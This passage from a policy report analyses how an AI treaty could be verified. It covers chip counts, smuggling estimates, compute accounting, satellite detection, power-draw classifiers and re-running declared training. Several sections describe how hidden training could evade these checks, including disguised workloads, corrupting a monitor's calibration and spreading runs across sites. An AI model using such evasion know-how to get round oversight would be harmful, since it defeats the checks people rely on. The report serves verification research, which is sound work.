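The gap between the number of chips and their H100 equivalents grew because the smuggled chips got faster. By Epoch AI's figures, the average smuggled chip was slightly slower than an H100 in 2024, when some were older A100s, and equal to 1.7 H100s in 2025, when many were B200s. The estimates for the two years also share a method. Epoch AI modeled its count of sellers on the CNAS work, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, so the agreement between the estimates is weak confirmation.

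### Customs, procurement and corporate records

Some of the most specific evidence comes from documents that the buyers and their governments published. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports what the nonprofit C4ADS found in three kinds of records. Chinese procurement notices from July 2025 to January 2026 showed universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Corporate records showed that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China.

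The universities paid about $30,000 per chip, and at that price the 50 shipments would hold around 450 chips. Together with the 56, that is roughly one-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem, partly because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. The university chips were small items in multimillion-dollar contracts, so a contract's title or value wouldn't necessarily have revealed them.

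Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement notices and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices openly named Nvidia products. They also identify the final buyer, which no production record does. Most of the buyers were institutions with ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

National trade statistics cover far larger volumes but do not identify buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 100,000 chips. Some of the difference may have innocent causes, such as the two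 countries classifying ordinary servers differently.

Company filings can sometimes identify a user. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents suggesting that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, uses banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot reportedly rents them from a drone distributor, which got them from a business owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

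Treaty inspectors might not find such evidence as easily. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so a university or an importer had little reason to hide a purchase from its own government. If China had itself agreed to restrict AI chips, a buyer breaking the rules would have much more reason to keep the purchase out of public records.

### Missing chips in a correct total

Every Nvidia chip smuggled to China had already passed through a foundry and a packaging plant, so an accurate production count would include it even if its location and user were unknown. An inspector could try to measure smuggling by subtracting the number of chips with known locations from the number made.

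Public estimates are too rough to reveal smuggled chips by subtracting declared holdings from total production. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the 20.2 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Its error in counting Oracle's chips had by itself inflated its ownership data by about a million. Exact factory records would remove most of the error in the production count, but an inspector would also need reliable declarations from every lawful owner.

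Subtracting declared dies from production records might not have caught the Sophgo case. If Sophgo had declared all 2.9 million dies as its own, the total would have matched TSMC's records. An inspector would have had to ask Sophgo to show the dies or the products that contained them, or open another company's processor, as TechInsights did.

A teardown of one chip is enough to connect a design to an unexpected user, but someone has to obtain that chip. Huawei sells Ascend processors to other companies, which gives outsiders a chance to get one. If a government used diverted dies only in its own secret data centers, outsiders would have far fewer chips to find.

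## What a chip count implies about possible training runs

If a registry is complete except for 50,000 chips, an inspector will want to know what someone could train with them. The calculation is simple, but the answer depends heavily on the size of training run that the treaty forbids.

### How many chips a run needs

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

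Utilization is again the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use the same formula to report how much computing each customer has done.

An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number uses 16 binary digits. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, such as 1,000 chips for 29 days or 79 chips for a year.

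Utilization is the hardest of the four to know from outside. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software, and that training commonly reaches about 50 percent. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying limits on large training runs, cautiously assumes 100 percent. On that assumption, 29,000 chip-days would be enough for 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of the run that produced Google's PaLM language model.

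Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the older A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit. The H100's speed also roughly doubles in 8-bit. A developer who managed to train in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization would need half as many chip-days, so an inspector who assumed 16-bit would underestimate what the chips could do.

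### Counting errors and treaty limits

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A 1 percent counting error would be 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, that many H100s could do 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold among the proposed bans, in about 3.5 hours, and 10^27 FLOP, the highest, in about 145 days.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-days | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Share of 20 million | Time on 200,000 H100s |
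|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 320 | 0.0016% | 3.5 hours |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 3,200 | 0.016% | 35 hours |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 0.16% | 14 days |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 320,000 | 1.6% | 145 days |

The fourth column shows how complete the accounts would have to be to rule out a hidden 90-day run. Inspectors could lose track of about one chip in 60 if the limit were 10^27 FLOP, but only about one in 62,000 if it were 10^24 FLOP.

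All of this assumes that the chips can work together. Chips in the same run constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections, and 200,000 chips in scattered warehouses can't share a run. Training also proceeds in steps that build on each other, so nobody could realistically finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in an afternoon. But the 200,000 chips could form 200 clusters of 1,000, and each cluster could finish a run of that size in 29 days.

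The number of chips that can usefully join one run is also limited, because they eventually spend more time moving data than calculating. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* put the largest efficient three-month run at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with the technology of the time. That is 20 times the highest threshold proposed for a ban, so this bottleneck wouldn't stop anyone from exceeding it.

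Public production estimates can easily be wrong by tens of percent, which makes them far too rough to rule out any of the runs in the table. Factory records could be nearly exact, but the list of where the chips are now would have to be just as accurate. If one chip in a thousand were broken, in transit or missing from the list because of a clerical mistake, 20,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Those chips could complete about 60 runs of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, but a single run of 10^27 FLOP would take them four years.

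*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft by Scher and colleagues, sets an even lower limit, covering any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to do 10^24 FLOP. No world total could be accurate enough to show whether someone had an extra cluster of 17 H100s.

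### The million-chip bound

Koopmanschap and Barten use production and ownership figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They start with Epoch AI's chip total of 20.2 million and subtract the 15.7 million that Epoch AI attributes to named companies, which leaves 4.5 million. They expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

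The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment presented without a calculation. Some of the remaining owners are well known, but Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China would alone account for two-thirds of the million.

A million H100-equivalents is about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s, so there could be far fewer physical chips to look for than the bound suggests.

A more serious problem is that knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Any of the named companies could put some of its chips in an undeclared building, perhaps on its government's orders. Megaspeed was known to have bought its chips, but Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find 50,000 of them. A hidden cluster could therefore draw on all 20.2 million chips, plus any missing from the sales estimates.

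In practice, other obstacles probably matter more than the supply of chips. A single site with a million H100s would need about 1.5 gigawatts, which is very hard to hide. The bound is more informative about the total that could be hidden across many sites.

Even if the bound is right, the missing million H100-equivalents could do 10^27 FLOP in 29 days at 40 percent utilization, and about 3 × 10^27 in 90 days. A hidden run using only those chips could exceed every limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

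### What a count does prove

A reliable count of a party's chips limits how much computing it could have done. A country that never had more than 1,000 H100s can't have done more than about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, even if every chip ran constantly at full speed. An inspector could therefore rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP within that year without seeing any code or entering a data center.

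Production dates lower the ceiling further, because a chip made partway through a year can be used for only the rest of it. The world's stock of chips roughly tripled during 2025. If it grew steadily, it provided only about two-thirds as many chip-days as the year-end stock would have provided over the full year.

A compute ceiling based on a chip count works best for countries and companies with few chips. The ceiling for the whole world is too high to exclude anything, since 20 million H100s at 40 percent utilization could do about 250 training runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year. To set a ceiling for one country or company, an inspector also has to know which chips it owns or can rent, and upstream data doesn't include that.

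### From a ceiling to compute accounting

If a party has enough chips to break the rules, compute accounting takes the ceiling as the total and subtracts verified use from it. Baker and colleagues explain that computing is the best resource to track because AI chips are specialized and take up a lot of space, while data and algorithms fit on a small disk, and electricity and water have many other uses.

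Shavit proposed a way to do this by sampling. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the part of the model in its memory, and inspectors would examine chips at random. The method works because a large run can't avoid using many chips:

minimum number of chips = H ÷ (a × T)

A training run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, where a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days needs at least 3,900 H100s at full speed. A developer with 100,000 H100s would have to use at least 3.9 percent of them.

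The chance that a random chip was not involved is then 96.1 percent, and the chance that 59 random chips were all uninvolved is 0.961^59, or just under 10 percent. About 59 inspections a month, or 708 a year, would therefore catch the run nine times out of ten. Shavit's figure is slightly higher, about 770 a year, because some chips may not have saved a record recently. His guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, since a record from the first half of a run could also come from a run that stopped before exceeding the limit.

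The number of inspections rises with the number of chips, and Shavit calculated that 10 million H100s would require about 77,000 a year. He also calculated that roughly 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, which together would have about 1.5 times the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate of 232 inspectors is for training runs of 10^25 FLOP, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspections.

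Inspectors can only sample chips that are on their list. Shavit would start tracking at the production line. Each holder would be responsible for any wafers or dies that go missing in its care, until the finished chip's identifier is entered in a directory under its owner's name. Inspectors could then compare a factory's total with the directory to see whether any chips are missing from it.

Chips sold before the directory began may be missing from it. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of these chips, and that they set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect. If 200,000 H100-equivalents stayed off the list, they could do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and inspectors could not detect this by sampling the listed chips.

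*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data center could argue that it complied with an agreement. The data center would log what its chips did, and inspectors would check the log, for instance by rerunning parts of the work on computers that both sides trust. The data center would then try to show that it had too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is hard to show with most methods of classifying what chips are doing.

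Baker and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. In one version, the inspector counts the hours that chips were active and compares them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Even an exact chip count can't show whether a developer carried out a secret training run, because the inspector still has to assume a utilization rate. Suppose a developer truthfully declares a run of 10^25 FLOP that kept 10,000 H100s busy for 29 days at 40 percent utilization. An inspector who thinks a skilled team would have reached 50 percent will conclude that the run needed only 231,000 of the 290,000 chip-days. The other 58,000 or so would be enough for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well over a limit of 10^24. The records would look the same if a developer had reached 50 percent and used the spare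 time for a secret run.

Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilization that developers achieve in practice, and helping less efficient developers reach it. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing a cluster could have done.

A customer could rent a modest number of chips from each of several cloud companies, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that the companies share their usage figures. Shavit notes that chip owners could similarly pool their chips in secret, each contributing a small fraction. He suggests treating all the owners as one, which would require many more inspections.

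### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors already work with accounts of this kind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how countries under the nonproliferation treaties declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors regularly check the declarations with on-site measurements. A discrepancy is tolerable if it is well below the amount needed for a bomb, just as 200 missing H100s would be tolerable under a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

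Chips are easier to count than nuclear material in one respect, since each can have its own serial number. But even a correct count can't show whether chips have trained a forbidden model, because they are still in their racks at the next inspection. A good enough measurement of a uranium store can expose a theft, because uranium taken for a bomb is no longer there.

The nuclear record also shows the danger of relying on declared sites. According to Baker, an earlier inspection system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system considerably, and Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest version.

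### The same chips can train and serve

Most AI chips can both train models and run them. Scher and Thiergart would like chips that can only run models, which inspectors could largely leave alone, but they think such chips may be extremely difficult to make. A well-resourced government could probably still find ways to train models on them.

This matters because a treaty may well allow one use and ban the other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would permit inference on existing models but not large-scale training, so it needs a separate way to check what declared chips are doing. Violators might even prefer to use declared chips for the main training run, because most of the computing power is there. They could first develop a new method on a small secret cluster, then train on a large monitored one.

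A developer with 100,000 H100s might use 90,000 to answer customers' questions and quietly move the other 10,000 to a training run. The training run would reach 10^25 FLOP after 29 days. The number of chips, their owner and their location would not change.

If the rules depend on the kind of model, knowing that a cluster is training something isn't enough to tell whether it complies. Shavit points out that identical hardware can be used to train a beneficial model or a criminal one, and that the two may differ only in their code and data.

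Chips also last for years, so it is hard to infer when a run took place from when its chips were made. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023. In any 30-day period since then, those chips could have completed about 500 training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

A fall in chip production doesn't mean a fall in training. If every factory stopped making AI chips, owners could keep training on the chips they already had until those wore out.

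### Training spread over many sites

Developers have traditionally trained large models in a single data center, where the chips can exchange data quickly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how newer algorithms could instead let big cloud companies link clusters in different places, or let volunteers pool their chips over the internet.

Decoupled DiLoCo, one of the newer methods, divides the chips into groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then send their accumulated changes to a central synchronizer, which merges them. The groups don't have to keep pace with each other, so a failure at one site doesn't stop the rest. In tests on models of various sizes, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found results comparable to those of ordinary training.

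*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of the method in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The groups trained a model with 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 24 gigabytes, which would take 38 to 96 seconds to send. Sending that much after every step would make training extremely slow, but the delay is minor if the groups exchange data only occasionally. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than conventional distributed training, and the model was as good as one trained in a single data center.

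A model of 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Meta's Llama 3 405B has 34 times as many. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible even for the largest models. The scale of such projects was growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thought them unlikely to match the computing power of the leading developers this decade.

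Large companies could spread training across multiple sites much sooner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, but predicts that developers will first build single sites of several gigawatts.

Those forecasts are about developers with nothing to hide. A government that was breaking a treaty would have a strong reason to spread its chips across many sites, even if that made training more expensive. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and argue that a state could easily afford to pay 30 percent more than it would for a run at one site. If the extra cost came from needing 30 percent more chip-time, the 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days instead of 29. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly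 as much as 5,500 American homes use.

Spreading a run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so a chip count still puts a ceiling on the run's size. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centers. But the count has to include all the chips a party could combine, including older ones. Decoupled DiLoCo can mix different generations of chips and run each at its own speed, so a few thousand A100s at one site could contribute to a run that mostly uses newer chips elsewhere.

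### The same ability from fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that the amount needed was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The estimate covers progress up to 2024, and the rate may well have changed since AI began to do a large share of AI research.

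More recent figures show a similar effect in inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This shows how quickly a chip count can go out of date as a guide to what the chips can do, although it doesn't measure the cost of training.

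Better algorithms also make counting errors more serious. If the world's stock of chips tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, a 1 percent error in the count would represent three times as much computing power as a year earlier. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability also fell to a third, the uncounted chips could train nine times as many such models as before.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips would still work under lower limits, because inspectors follow each chip from the factory. Chips that were already hidden when the treaty began are a bigger worry. At the 2024 rate of progress, an ability that first took 10^27 FLOP to train would take only 10^24 FLOP a little over six years later. A hidden cluster of a few hundred H100s, far too small to be dangerous at first, could then train a model with that ability in about three months. Its owner wouldn't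 need to buy new chips, so the factories would have nothing to report.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the treaty. Better algorithms also let the developers with the most chips build still more capable models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that watching the largest chip holders may be enough if governments mainly want to oversee the most advanced models at any given time. Keeping a particular ability out of everyone's hands is much harder. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could do that indefinitely, and see verification as a way to give governments time to prepare defenses before the ability spreads.

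## Experiments that detect sites and training directly

A chip count can't show which building the chips are in or what they are used for, so researchers have tested other methods. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal large sites, sensors on power supplies can distinguish training from other work, and inspectors can re-run parts of a declared training run to check that it happened as described. Most of the experiments date from 2026, and most are small.

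### Finding sites from above

In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

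Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the sample size or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. That false positive rate matters a great deal in a search of a whole country, because if a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They attribute the drop in detection below that size mainly to cooling equipment, which is also one of the features Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses for its catalog of large sites.

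| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How well the site stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very well, and hiding it would be difficult |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Well, because the building covers only about 2,000 square meters and few buildings that small have cooling towers |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Poorly, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
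| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not at all, because the site fits in a 12-meter container |

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady load of 10 megawatts is unusual, but an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw at least that much, and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of millions of American businesses. Inspectors need a utility's help to see its records and a country's permission to fly over it for closer pictures, but they need neither to use satellites.

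Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may do better with sources that outside researchers don't have. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

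A limit in megawatts also allows more computing power as chips become more efficient. B200s provide about 75 percent more computing power than H100s for the same number of megawatts.

How useful satellites are therefore depends on the compute threshold the treaty sets. The 320,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would draw more than 400 megawatts, and a single site of that size would be hard to miss. But a much smaller site with 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, which is 30 times the lowest threshold proposed for a ban.

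Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each, if it had the chips. Baker and colleagues list satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as one of several methods.

### Measuring a single chip

The electricity that chips use can show whether they are training a model, which even a clear picture of the data center can't. In each training step, a chip runs data through the model, works out how to change the model's parameters, and then updates them. Inference only runs data through the model. The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power.

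In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern with a Rogowski probe, a loop that clamps around a cable and measures changes in the current. They made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data.

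The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the hardest one. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise raised detection to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But the study covers a single chip, and inspectors would need physical access to attach a probe.

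Chips also have built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used them on a much wider range of hardware in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, taking nine measurements each second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but this fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the most difficult disguised workloads.

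It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training. At that rate, 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 300 false alarms if each did one run. The operator also controls the chips, so the method works only if the hardware prevents anyone from changing the readings.

### Learning what permitted work looks like

Both of those classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a model that learned only from the current an H200 draws while idle or doing inference, the two activities the operator had declared. The model flagged anything else as suspicious.

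Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and divided it into short windows. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When it monitored the current continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

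One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the rate held and every chip in a cluster of 10,000 had its own sensor, inspectors would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. They might be able to ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run keeps many chips busy at once, but Kimpson's single-chip experiment doesn't test this.

The result also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the model flags it as a violation. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that at once and could make a better recording.

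A dishonest operator can create a more dangerous problem by training a model while inspectors are recording, because the monitor will then treat training as normal. It can miss hidden training later without raising any alarms on permitted work, so inspectors get no sign that the recording was bad. They need another way to know what the chip was doing during the recording.

Monitors could run the permitted work themselves on a chip they control. But Kimpson's experiment used only one H200, so it doesn't show whether a recording of one chip is good enough for monitoring another. It also didn't test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

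### Metering a whole data center

Attaching a probe to every chip would be a lot of work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could detect a large training run instead.

When many chips train one model together, they calculate for a fraction of a second, then exchange results. They use less power during the exchange, so the data center's total demand rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this regular rhythm because the system keeps adding new requests and finishing old ones.

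The rhythm of a real training run drifts, for example when one slow chip holds up the others. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method that can follow a changing frequency. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices and looks for the path through them with the highest score:

score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency jumps) ÷ number of slices

Contrast measures how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in its slice. The penalty for jumps stops the method from linking unrelated bursts of noise. For a jump of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second, the penalty is one unit of contrast.

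In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute windows. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent of those with a moderately drifting rhythm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the first method detected only about a third of runs.

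A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent error rate per window would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest data center. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive windows and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent for the whole run.

They also tested eight ways of hiding training, and only an extreme version of one worked well, hiding it in up to 73 percent of the windows. The combined test still detected 44 percent of these runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Most of the rest would probably have gone undetected however long the meter ran, because their windows looked almost the same as those of permitted work.

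In experiments, an operator hiding in this way needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model. At the lower figure, a run that would take 10,000 H100s 29 days would take them 56 days. The researchers measured this on a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a leading model could be quite different.

The detection results have a more basic limit, because the power data was simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements but had to design the inference part themselves, and they have not yet tested the method at a real data center. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use that some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents, could share. If a treaty allowed small training runs, the meter might detect those too, and it couldn't show whether a run was above the threshold.

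*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives reasons to doubt that total energy use is a better guide to the size of a run. Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, power readings on A100 chips could leave room for hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the chips' declared capacity. With several added restrictions, including re-running the declared work, the hidden share fell to 5.9 percent. If the same share applied to a cluster of 10,000 A100s, it would equal 590 chips running at full speed, enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

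### Re-running declared work

None of these sensors can show which model a developer trained or what data went into it. Inspectors can check that by repeating some of the declared work and comparing the results.

Training can be checked by repeating a few steps from a known starting state, which gives the same result apart from small rounding differences. The developer therefore has to save the state of the training run at intervals, along with the data used in each step. Repeating an entire run from scratch wouldn't be a reliable check. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs with different random starting points end with different but equally valid parameters.

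Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built such a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further for a particular task. The company first seals its records with hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone changed the records. The auditor then chooses steps at random, loads the last saved state before each one, and repeats the training from there. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit.

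The chance of catching a false record depends on how many there are:

chance of detection = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

N is the number of steps in the run, k the number of false steps, and s the number of steps the auditor checks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5 percent if there is one and 41 percent if there are ten. To have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten, the auditor would have to check 41 steps, about a fifth of the run.

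Xia and colleagues also tried directing more of the checks at steps with unusual readings. This cut the auditing time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests but raised it by 38 percent in a third, where the false steps looked normal.

Exact repetition is harder when the inspector's chips differ from the developer's, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by measuring how far honest repetitions on different chips diverge, then rejecting results outside that range. The system caught every kind of cheating tested and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest results when the training setup stayed the same. It added 14.3 percent to the total computation. Like Kimpson's monitor, it needs an honest calibration.

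These systems mostly guard against a company that does less work than it promised, or does it badly. A government hiding a forbidden run might instead carry out every declared step perfectly, and re-running those steps would then find nothing wrong. Re-running would still help with compute accounting, by showing how much chip time the declared work needed.

The accounts would also have to cover declared inference, which can take up a large share of a developer's chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that inspectors can exactly reproduce the results of modern inference software if they know certain details of how the work ran.

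The inspector also needs evidence that the declared work is what the cluster ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a hash and a time for all data entering and leaving the cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches this record. So far the device is only a schematic design.

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle. In ReplayAudit, the auditor sees the model and the training data, which few leading developers would show to a rival country's inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to run the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, but rates this kind of verification as still needing research and development. Baker and colleagues list another open problem, recognizing code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

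It is also uncertain whether the results of the exact repetition tests hold at larger scale. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 3 405B has about 29 times as many and was trained on thousands of chips at once.

### What production data would add

Inspectors who use sensors need to know how many chips should have them. In the earlier example, 50,000 of a million chips are undeclared. Even if every declared chip had a perfect sensor and no sensor detected training, inspectors would learn nothing about the other 50,000. Without the production figure, they might not realize that any were missing.

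These methods also require knowing which models of chip are in use. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized ordinary training on new runs perfectly when it had learned from the same model of chip. When it had learned from one model of data center chip and was tested on another, its accuracy was usually still above 90 percent. But its accuracy often fell below 50 percent when it had learned only from a consumer chip. Re-running and power measurements also depend on the hardware.

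Foundries and packaging plants could warn inspectors about a new chip model up to five months before it was in use. Inspectors could use that time to obtain a few of the chips and record how they behave. They would still need a registry or a visit to learn which chip models were in a particular building.

Sensors can supply information that production records lack, such as when training starts. Kimpson's monitor typically detected the start within seconds. But a sensor covers only the chips it is attached to, and a meter only the building it serves.

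Finding the missing 50,000 chips would therefore depend on other evidence, such as satellite images, customs records or informants. If they were H100s split evenly among ten sites, each site would need about 7 megawatts, less than any site Clymer's classifier found. Each site could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

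## Which treaty provisions upstream data can support

An AI treaty would contain many provisions about factories, warehouses, data centers and models. A foundry's wafer count is strong evidence about compliance with some of them and irrelevant to others, so each type needs to be assessed separately.

The most detailed text to test is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections. Separate articles cover training, existing chips, chip production and chip use.

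### The limits in the drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in the four proposals that set any. These are the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table below converts limits on speed into numbers of H100s, using the chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. "Oversight" means monitoring in the MIRI draft and licensing in the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

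| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Training oversight (FLOP) | Cluster ban | Cluster oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
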